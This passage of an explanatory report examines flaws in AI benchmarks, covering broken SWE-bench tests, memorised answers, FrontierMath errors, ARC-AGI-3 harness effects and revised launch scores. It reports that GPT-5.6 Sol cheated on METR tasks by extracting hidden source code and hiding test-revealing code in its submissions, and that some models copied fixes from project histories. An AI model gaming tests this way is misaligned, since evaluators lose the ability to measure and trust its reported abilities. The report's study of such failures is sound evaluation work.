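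Two of the three researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells AI programming tools, but they found the same pattern in models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. A second study, *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025), found that Claude models were six times better at finding the edited files on SWE-bench Verified than on other benchmarks. Neither result shows how many points of a model's score came from memory, because finding the right file is only the first step of a repair.

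### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the tests were at fault for the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

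In 49 of the 82, the tests required a detail that was not in the issue. One issue was a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to read type hints when it draws diagrams. The official fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, so a working solution that used any other name would fail.

In another 26 problems, the tests checked for features that the problem description didn't mention. For example, the official fix for one problem in SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs at once. SWE-bench Verified describes only one of them but tests for all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed. The other seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

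The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a strong model struggled with them. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record.

Inside knowledge helped GPT-5.2 solve 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter named `edit_only` that is not specified in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Unfair tests can therefore favour models that have memorized more, and a rising score may reflect more exposure to the answers.

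OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each problem. All three could reproduce parts of some descriptions or fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this when the prompt contained nothing about the problem except its ID number. GPT-5 had access to the answers during the questioning, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much. OpenAI published striking examples but didn't say how many problems each model had memorised.

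### The replacement was broken too

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, released by Scale AI with 731 public problems in four programming languages. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety moved its public dashboard to the new test, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on the test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

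In July 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 problems as suspicious. AI agents then investigated the flagged problems under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged problem and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's problems are broken.

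That estimate could be too low, because OpenAI reported no review of the 445 problems its filter had passed. It could also be too high, because the engineers saw only problems already under suspicion and could read the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion.

Some of the broken tests were too weak and let incomplete repairs pass. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's problems, while the AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. Without these problems, 23% to 25% of the benchmark still had faults that should cause good patches to fail, so a model that didn't cheat should have scored about 77% at most. The best models had already passed 80%, perhaps partly because some of the faults were less serious than OpenAI thought, but Jain's results suggest that looking up the answers also helped.

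Before OpenAI reported that SWE-bench Pro was flawed, Artificial Analysis had already dropped it from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it also put an asterisk beside the model's SWE-bench Pro score, warning of "evidence of memorization".

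#### Whether anyone has checked OpenAI's audits

OpenAI had helped to create SWE-bench Verified and competed on both tests. It was retiring a benchmark on which Anthropic's models had held the top score for most of the benchmark's history, and faulty tests gave OpenAI an excuse for its own models' failures. But its audits also revealed that its reviewers had missed dozens of faults in 2024, that GPT-5.2 had memorised answers, and that its advice about SWE-bench Pro, given only five months earlier, had been wrong.

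Outsiders can't repeat either audit in full because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each problem (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*), but they have tested parts of its conclusions. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) followed up the claim about memory, using human experts in place of GPT-5. The experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and recorded when it produced details they had not yet shown it.

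Datacurve, which was launching its own programming benchmark, DeepSWE, had examined SWE-bench Pro in May. It found wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it reviewed, VentureBeat reported. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, although OpenAI counted problems rather than attempts. Datacurve's attempts also came from only 30 problems, according to ProPakistani (2026). With so few, even a simple count of broken problems would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. The problems were a random sample, unlike OpenAI's. Datacurve had an interest in finding that its competitor's graders were unreliable.

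A small result from the testing organisation METR is a reason not to blame most SWE-bench Verified failures on the tests. METR asked maintainers to review patches that had failed the tests, and they found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one of 27 issues. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit of the benchmark, but the two measured different things. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test could reject a correct patch, while METR's reviewers judged whether the rejected patch was in fact correct. A patch can be wrong even if its test is unfair. OpenAI had also picked out the problems where faults were most likely.

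### Would the maintainers accept it?

METR (2026) examined those 27 issues as a side check in a larger study of whether patches that pass the tests are good enough to use. It recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and showed them 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems. Five models wrote the patches, and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches came from Epoch AI's restricted runs, so the agents could not have looked up the fixes.

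The maintainers reviewed the AI patches mixed with 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing who had written each one. The projects had accepted those human fixes years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

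Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 points below the test score. Some patches were only untidy, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug. An earlier study also found that some passing patches were wrong, partly because SWE-bench did not run all of the projects' tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* gives the share as 7.8%.

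METR did not conclude that the models could not do better. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the patch after comments from the maintainers. Newer models might also do better. But a buyer who reads 60% on SWE-bench Verified as "resolves 60% of our bugs" would still expect far too much from an agent working alone.

### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

Faulty marking also lowered scores in mathematics. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, the benchmark OpenAI had paid for. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The 147 faulty problems were 42% of the original 350.

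If every error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the first version of FrontierMath. All scores rose on the second version, while the rankings stayed broadly the same, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

This is what one would expect if the errors had nothing to do with any particular model. Suppose that two models can really solve 60% and 50% of the problems, and that 42% of the answers in the key are wrong. On average they would score

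0.58 × 60% ≈ 35% and 0.58 × 50% = 29%

The better model still comes first, but its lead has shrunk from ten points to six, which makes close competitors harder to tell apart. Anyone who used the scores to judge how much mathematics AI could do, as many people did after o3's launch, was relying on scores that were too low for the intended problems.

Epoch AI deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing correction, but the errors had remained for 19 months in a benchmark that almost nobody else could inspect.

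### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's score depended on how METR treated cheating, a problem that no correction to an answer key could solve.

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. It gives the model more than 100 programming tasks that take skilled people anything from a few minutes to a day, then estimates the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. (The model itself may finish much faster or slower.) The method amounts to fitting a curve such as

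p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The longest tasks strongly affect h. If β = 1 and all the tasks last 16 hours, a model that succeeds on a third of them has an h of 8 hours, and one that succeeds on 80% has an h of 64 hours. So a change in how the tester marks a few long tasks can multiply h.

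GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of these tasks. In one, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of harness, and calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
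|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure is a sensible deterrent, but it understates the model's ability if the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as success rewards the model for finding a flaw in the test, which is a real skill but not the one METR set out to measure. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The remaining data could establish so little that the upper limit was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

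METR refused to endorse any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The first would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The last amounts to nearly seven working weeks. METR judged that the model was not far ahead of other leading models, but based this on the general trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

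OpenAI had given METR early technical access under a confidentiality agreement and had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions, but disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information. It advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The published result was unflattering to OpenAI, which is some reassurance that the review did not suppress bad news.

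### Publishing the audit with the score

METR's readers could see how much the result depended on one decision. Buyers of programming tools seldom get that much information. Ganhotra, whose article *Communications of the ACM* has accepted, proposes a rule for fixing this: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a ranking would also have to publish:

- the results of any manual review, including which problems the reviewers removed
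- the unstated requirements that the tests enforce
- the precautions against leaked answers
- a second score on the cleanest part of the benchmark, where there is one.

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe what the test contained, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has the faults that OpenAI found in the public tests.

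An audit trail could leak answers. A public note that a test demands a function called `get_annotation` would give the next model the exact name it needs. The owner of a benchmark still in use could reduce this risk by showing the details only to independent reviewers and publishing the totals. The risk hardly matters for SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI no longer uses it and thinks that others should not either. OpenAI could therefore publish its verdicts on the 138 problems and let other engineers check them.

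## GPT-6 Astra and the choice of test software, July to September 2026

On 29 July 2026 OpenAI complained that the test software for ARC-AGI-3, the newest of ARC Prize's puzzle benchmarks, had made GPT-5.6 Sol look much weaker than it was. A month earlier, METR had ended up with three different scores for Sol because the model cheated. Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. When OpenAI changed two settings, Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

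The choice of software made an even bigger difference to the scores of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September. That day, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% with its own Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. OpenAI advertised the 99.9% score.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning, and a model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Each game has several levels, and in the later ones the player must combine what they learned in the earlier ones.

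The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out the scoring. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline h for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it. If a model finishes the level in a actions, it scores

min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, no game can score above 100%, and the final score is the average across games.

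ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. But OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The best model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games.

There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. ARC Prize excludes public-game scores from its official leaderboard because developers can prepare for those games. To show this, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

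### What the harness threw away

A reasoning model writes private working before each reply. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), ARC Prize's harness discarded this working after every move. Suppose a model discovers that a key rotates all the blue pieces, plans six moves and makes the first. On its next turn it can see that move and any short note it wrote in its reply, but not the plan. It has to work out the game again and may reach a different conclusion.

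The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Most of that history was grids. If each cell takes one character, a grid takes

64 × 64 = 4,096 characters

and the model can see at most about 42 of them. One level of a public game takes people around 50 actions, so even a model as efficient as a person would have lost its first observations before finishing. It could protect itself only by repeating its important findings in its replies.

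OpenAI kept the private reasoning from one move to the next and replaced the deletions with compaction, in which the system summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. Sol's score nearly tripled, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to interpret the game afresh on every turn. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first.

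OpenAI was defending its own product, and it reported no score for either setting alone. It also didn't test its rivals' models with equivalent features, so the experiment doesn't show whether Sol's place in the ranking was wrong. But the games and both settings are publicly available, so anyone willing to pay for the computation can repeat the test.

The gain on public games can't simply be applied to the official 7.8%, because the two sets differ in difficulty. (ARC Prize has been inconsistent about how. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, while the testing policy that ARC Prize published later describes them as harder.)

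#### Why ARC Prize had kept its software bare

Before the benchmark's release, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the others. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, but on another game it scored 0% either way. ARC Prize concluded that scores obtained with such software reflect the ingenuity of the people who wrote it. In March it therefore ruled that official scores would come from models without any special harness.

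That objection doesn't fit OpenAI's two settings very well. Neither contains a strategy for playing games, and OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that developers would build the most general ideas from harness research into their own services, as OpenAI had done with step-by-step reasoning in o1.

### Astra's two scores

By September ARC Prize had decided to test both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

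| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

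The last row shows that Astra scored 96.7% on the Adapter with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. This is probably because success in these games depends more on memory than on careful reasoning about any one move. On the Standard harness, Astra can use a great deal of computation to recover information it had a minute earlier, while on the Adapter it still has that information.

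Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra probably did some working. A model with no private reasoning can still work through a problem in its visible reply, and both harnesses can carry visible text forward. This might explain why Astra did twice as well on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. At low effort, it may have worked through the problem in private reasoning, which the harness discarded. ARC Prize does not offer an explanation, and testing this one would require comparing the replies at the two settings.

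Astra's skill at taking notes probably helped it on the Standard harness. It invented a shorthand for each game and used it to record the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the moves it still had to make. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", describes a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely.

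The small differences among the Adapter scores mean little, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. The gap between the two harnesses is far too large and consistent to dismiss that way. The Adapter also cost less at every level of effort. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster with the Adapter.

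Astra was expensive to run with either harness. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize had paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. All twelve runs in the table cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

#### What 62.7% means

A score of 62.7% could come from very different performances. The scoring squares a model's efficiency, so a model that finished every level would get this score if it used about 26% more actions than people, since 1/1.26² is roughly 0.63. A model that matched people's efficiency on some levels and failed the rest could get the same score.

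ARC Prize's observations suggest the second pattern. It had expected models to need much more exploration than people even in games they could solve, but found that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game. At maximum effort on the Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. If the same holds on the Standard harness, Astra lost points there mostly on games or levels it didn't finish.

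### The wrong pair of numbers

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, included a benchmark table with a row listing scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra's score came from OpenAI's own harness. The other two came from the Standard harness. The row therefore compared a new model that could retain its reasoning with older ones that could not.

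The fair comparison is between the two models' scores on the Standard harness, 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. Astra still leads by 55 points, with eight times Sol's score. Comparing Astra's Adapter score with Sol's Standard score increases the lead to 92 points. Comparing both models on the Adapter would also be fair, but ARC Prize's post doesn't include an Adapter score for Sol. The rise to 38.3% on public games suggests that it would be well above 7.8%.

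Opus 5 might also have scored higher with different software. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by the chip company Nvidia. Clearing every level doesn't guarantee full marks, because the score also depends on the number of actions taken, but the result is a reason not to attribute Astra's lead in OpenAI's table to the model alone.

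Journalists had the information they needed on launch day. Buntz's (2026) report for R&D World, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, gave the 62.7% in its headline and the 99.9% in its first paragraph. TNW, a technology news site, at first repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness, and later acknowledged the mistake. In October, Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an article about how much harnesses matter, still listed the 99.9% among Astra's results without naming the harness.

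#### A common interface or the developer's own

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness for comparing companies because no developer can gain on it by writing a better summariser. It also believes this interface should be enough for a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

However, using the same interface for every model puts some at a greater disadvantage than others. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, and a competitor's model that puts more of its thinking into visible notes would lose less without it. ARC Prize set its baseline with human testers who could remember their plans from one move to the next, so the Adapter is closer to those conditions in this respect.

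The Adapter is also closer to what customers get. TNW objected that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. This seems exaggerated, since by TNW's own account any developer can use the same features, and OpenAI applies them in its products. A business choosing software for long tasks would learn more from the Adapter score. A researcher who wants to know whether Astra is a better model than Opus 5 should start with the Standard score.

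ARC Prize decided to report both from then on and to label each clearly. Its online testing policy still included this commitment in late November. The decision relaxed its March rule but gives readers more information, and ARC Prize, not the developer, runs the test in both cases.

ARC Prize also refused to treat either score as proof of AGI. It called the result a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals. Its co-founder Mike Knoop said the evidence was still lacking, according to TNW. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was less careful, announcing that "AGI has arrived" in a post that also promoted the 400,000 graphics chips about to come online.

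OpenAI's announcement quoted a more flattering assessment from ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, who said Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". He was referring to the 96% of levels on which Astra beat the human baseline. The quotation doesn't mention that Astra got this result on the Adapter.

### The scores that changed after publication

OpenAI had given journalists a draft of the announcement that listed the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% instead of 99.9%. Both scores appear in ARC Prize's table, one at maximum effort and the other at high effort. OpenAI may just have replaced one Adapter run with a higher-scoring one, which would fit its stated practice of reporting the highest score at any effort level.

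Other scores changed after the announcement went online on 3 September. The table shows the main changes that Forlini found in the archived copies. OpenAI kept editing the page after her article, so the last column comes from a copy dated 5 September:

| Score | First version | Later on 3 September | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
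| Sol, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol, OpenAI's recent-vulnerabilities test | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

Some edits made Astra look better by halving its reported hallucination rate and taking almost ten points off the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in mathematics, the subject OpenAI had chosen for its opening paragraph. Others made Astra look weaker by comparison. They doubled Sol's score on the vulnerabilities test, which made Astra's improvement look smaller, and added nearly two points each to two Anthropic models' scores on a medical benchmark. By 5 September OpenAI had undone every change in the table. Fable 5.1's mathematics score was the last to be corrected and was 83% when Forlini wrote.

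OpenAI said that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points with the model version, harness and run, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of "available model performance". This explanation is specific enough to assess in one case. OpenAI said that Sol's 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy, which is a valid reason to go back to 5.5%.

It explains the mathematics scores less well, since they differ by about ten points, not a few. But the percentages match a test of 41 problems, on which 36 right answers make 87.8% and 32 make 78%. A second run could easily change the results on four problems, or OpenAI could have switched to another published result. Forlini notes that developers usually take rivals' scores from leaderboards.

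OpenAI also changed its explanation for taking the page down for more than an hour. It first blamed a bug, then an internet outage, and finally said that it could not disclose the reason but that the reason was unrelated to the scores.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. They said a company can do this quickly and that it helps with marketing. They also found that Astra's system card, the technical document published with the model, gave barely any details of the hallucination test and left out the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the late changes, because the model and the test settings often keep changing until launch.

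The archived pages aren't enough to choose between these explanations, because they show the old and new scores but not the runs behind them. A company correcting mistakes would leave much the same record as one looking for better numbers. It would help if companies followed a norm Chen suggested and reported what changed in the test whenever they revised a score.

### Artificial Analysis and its new index

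Artificial Analysis, the firm that had tested Reflection 70B, at first found Astra little better than Sol. On its Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Astra got 61.2 and Sol got 60.9. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* preserves the original verdict that Astra used fewer tokens than Sol "for similar performance", but that its higher prices outweighed the saving.

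The next day the firm added two tests to the index, one of long office projects and one of reading professional documents, and dropped GPQA-Diamond because leading models were scoring close to the maximum (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers, from 20% to 40%, to make the index harder to game. Astra now came second, four points ahead of Sol.

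A second revision followed on 7 September. Artificial Analysis replaced its test of command-line work with a harder edition and exchanged a banking test for one of business tasks across many applications, which raised the private share to 45%. Within four days of its launch, Astra had risen from well behind Fable 5.1 to level with it:

| Model | Old index, 3 September | New index, 7 September |
|---|---|---|
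| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 |

All the scores fell because the new tests were harder, but Astra's fell by about 8 points and the others' by 12 to 14. The two tests that arrived on 7 September account for a good part of its new lead over Sol. Astra beat Sol by 19.2 points on the command-line test, which has a weight of 10%, and by about 8.5 on the business test, which has a weight of 5%. Together they contribute

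0.10 × 19.2 + 0.05 × 8.5 ≈ 2.3 points

of a six-point lead.

The verdict changed along with the scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 9 September that Astra tied for first place at about 40% of Fable 5.1's cost per task. The verdict changed partly because the headline now compared Astra with Fable 5.1, a more expensive model. Astra still cost about 60% more per task than Sol.

Given the timing, a sceptic could suspect that the firm changed its tests to raise Astra's score. According to TNW, Astra had done worse than Sol on tests of banking support, scientific programming, long documents and general office work. The firm removed the banking test and corrected its marking of the programming and long-document tests. The programming test, for example, could previously fail correct code for being slow.

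The details make it less likely that the firm changed the index to help Astra. The firm kept the general office test, on which Astra still trailed Sol, at a weight of 10%. It gave the largest weight, 15%, to the new test of long projects, which Anthropic's models led. Replacing GPQA-Diamond was overdue because the test barely separates the models. OpenAI's own table has Astra at 96% and Sol at 94.6%.

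Artificial Analysis said it had planned the changes for months and had held them back to keep the index stable during recent launches. It could still have chosen the date after seeing Astra's first result. It could avoid that suspicion in future by announcing revision dates in advance, or by publishing scores on both the old and new indices for a while.

Astra was about level with Sol on the old collection of tests and ahead on the new one, so the rebuilt index doesn't show that the first verdict was wrong. Whether Astra was worth its higher price depended on what a customer needed it for. Its hallucination rate on the firm's knowledge test was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol, but Sol still produced the best-presented documents of any model.

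Artificial Analysis has since changed the index again to give equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Coding and science had counted for 20% each in the September version. Astra's 53 can therefore be compared directly with a newer model's score only if both come from the same version of the index.

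## Doubts that later tests did not bear out, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI complained that ARC-AGI-3 had made its model look weaker than it was. Critics had raised the same kind of objection a year earlier to a study by six Apple researchers. The study, published in June 2025, presented evidence that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets hard enough. Critics soon found that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others needed longer answers than the models could write.

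### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) distrusted mathematics benchmarks, partly because of contamination. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 edition, although people did better. The researchers therefore chose four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time.

In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers along a line and restacking blocks.

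The models had to write out every move, and a program checked each one, failing any attempt that contained an illegal move. Shojaee and colleagues ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size on models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for Claude and DeepSeek.

On the smallest puzzles, models without private reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on larger ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero. In Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method made almost no difference.

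Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Gary Marcus went further in an essay, "A knockout blow for LLMs", which became the most popular he had published.

Apple develops AI models too, so it could have benefited from a paper that made other companies' models look bad. Marcus recalls in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that many readers thought the paper was biased. Apple's possible interest is a reason to check the experiment, but it doesn't show why Apple published the paper. The prompts were public, and other researchers could run the puzzles themselves.

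### Impossible crossings and very long answers

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. The paper's main criticism is correct, although Marcus dismissed the paper as an error-ridden joke. The boat in Apple's river-crossing puzzle held three people, so the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. Apple tested larger groups anyway and marked the models wrong for failing.

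Lawsen also objected to the length of the answers. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimated that each move takes ten tokens to write:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 82,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 328,000 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could write out the Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks, however well it reasoned. The solution for 15 disks is about five times the limit. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the 15-disk solution, several models succeeded nearly every time, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to establish a reliable success rate, and the models may have remembered the program, since Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise.

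The token limit can't explain why the models began failing at eight disks, where the answer uses only 4% of that limit. Lawsen conceded this and suggested that the models were choosing to stop early. In another user's test, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But the moves in an answer that stops early should still be legal. Shojaee and colleagues found that with ten disks, the first wrong move typically came within the first hundred or so moves.

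They later removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They explained the second change by saying that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size, though those puzzles can't be solved at all. They maintained that their conclusion still held because most models had already failed at three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings.

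### What the repeat tests found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles on a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using slightly modified versions of Apple's prompts. They made ten attempts at each puzzle and used only solvable versions of River Crossing. Gemini reliably solved River Crossing with up to 100 pairs.

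This result is less impressive than it sounds, because those puzzles used a boat for four. Two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, so nobody is separated from their agent. Moving N pairs this way takes 2N − 3 crossings, or 197 for 100 pairs, but the solver only has to repeat the same pattern. Gemini had much more trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. Apple therefore had a fair reason not to replace its impossible puzzles with large, easy ones.

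Gemini's results with a two-person boat are more damaging to Apple's conclusion. Apple had used that boat in the puzzle with three pairs and said that most models already failed there. Gemini, a reasoning model available in 2025, had little trouble with the solvable two-person-boat puzzles.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini on Tower of Hanoi by asking for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. Gemini never had to write a long answer, but it still failed consistently at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse: they began to struggle at four disks, and often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

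#### Small slips or a collapse of reasoning

The experiment rules out the output limit as the cause of the failures at eight disks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the failures to the structure of the puzzle. But they still required all 255 moves to be right, and a small chance of error on each move would be enough to make most attempts fail.

DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 18.2% of Apple's eight-disk puzzles. If each move has the same independent chance p of being correct, then

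p²⁵⁵ = 0.182, so p ≈ 0.993

A model that got 99.3% of its moves right would solve about 81% of five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, but only 0.1% of ten-disk puzzles, even though it would be equally skilled at choosing a move in both.

Real errors are not independent, and Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a formula of this kind fits the data badly. They propose that small errors arise in a model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The errors build up over a long task until the model picks a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of plausible ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

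accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

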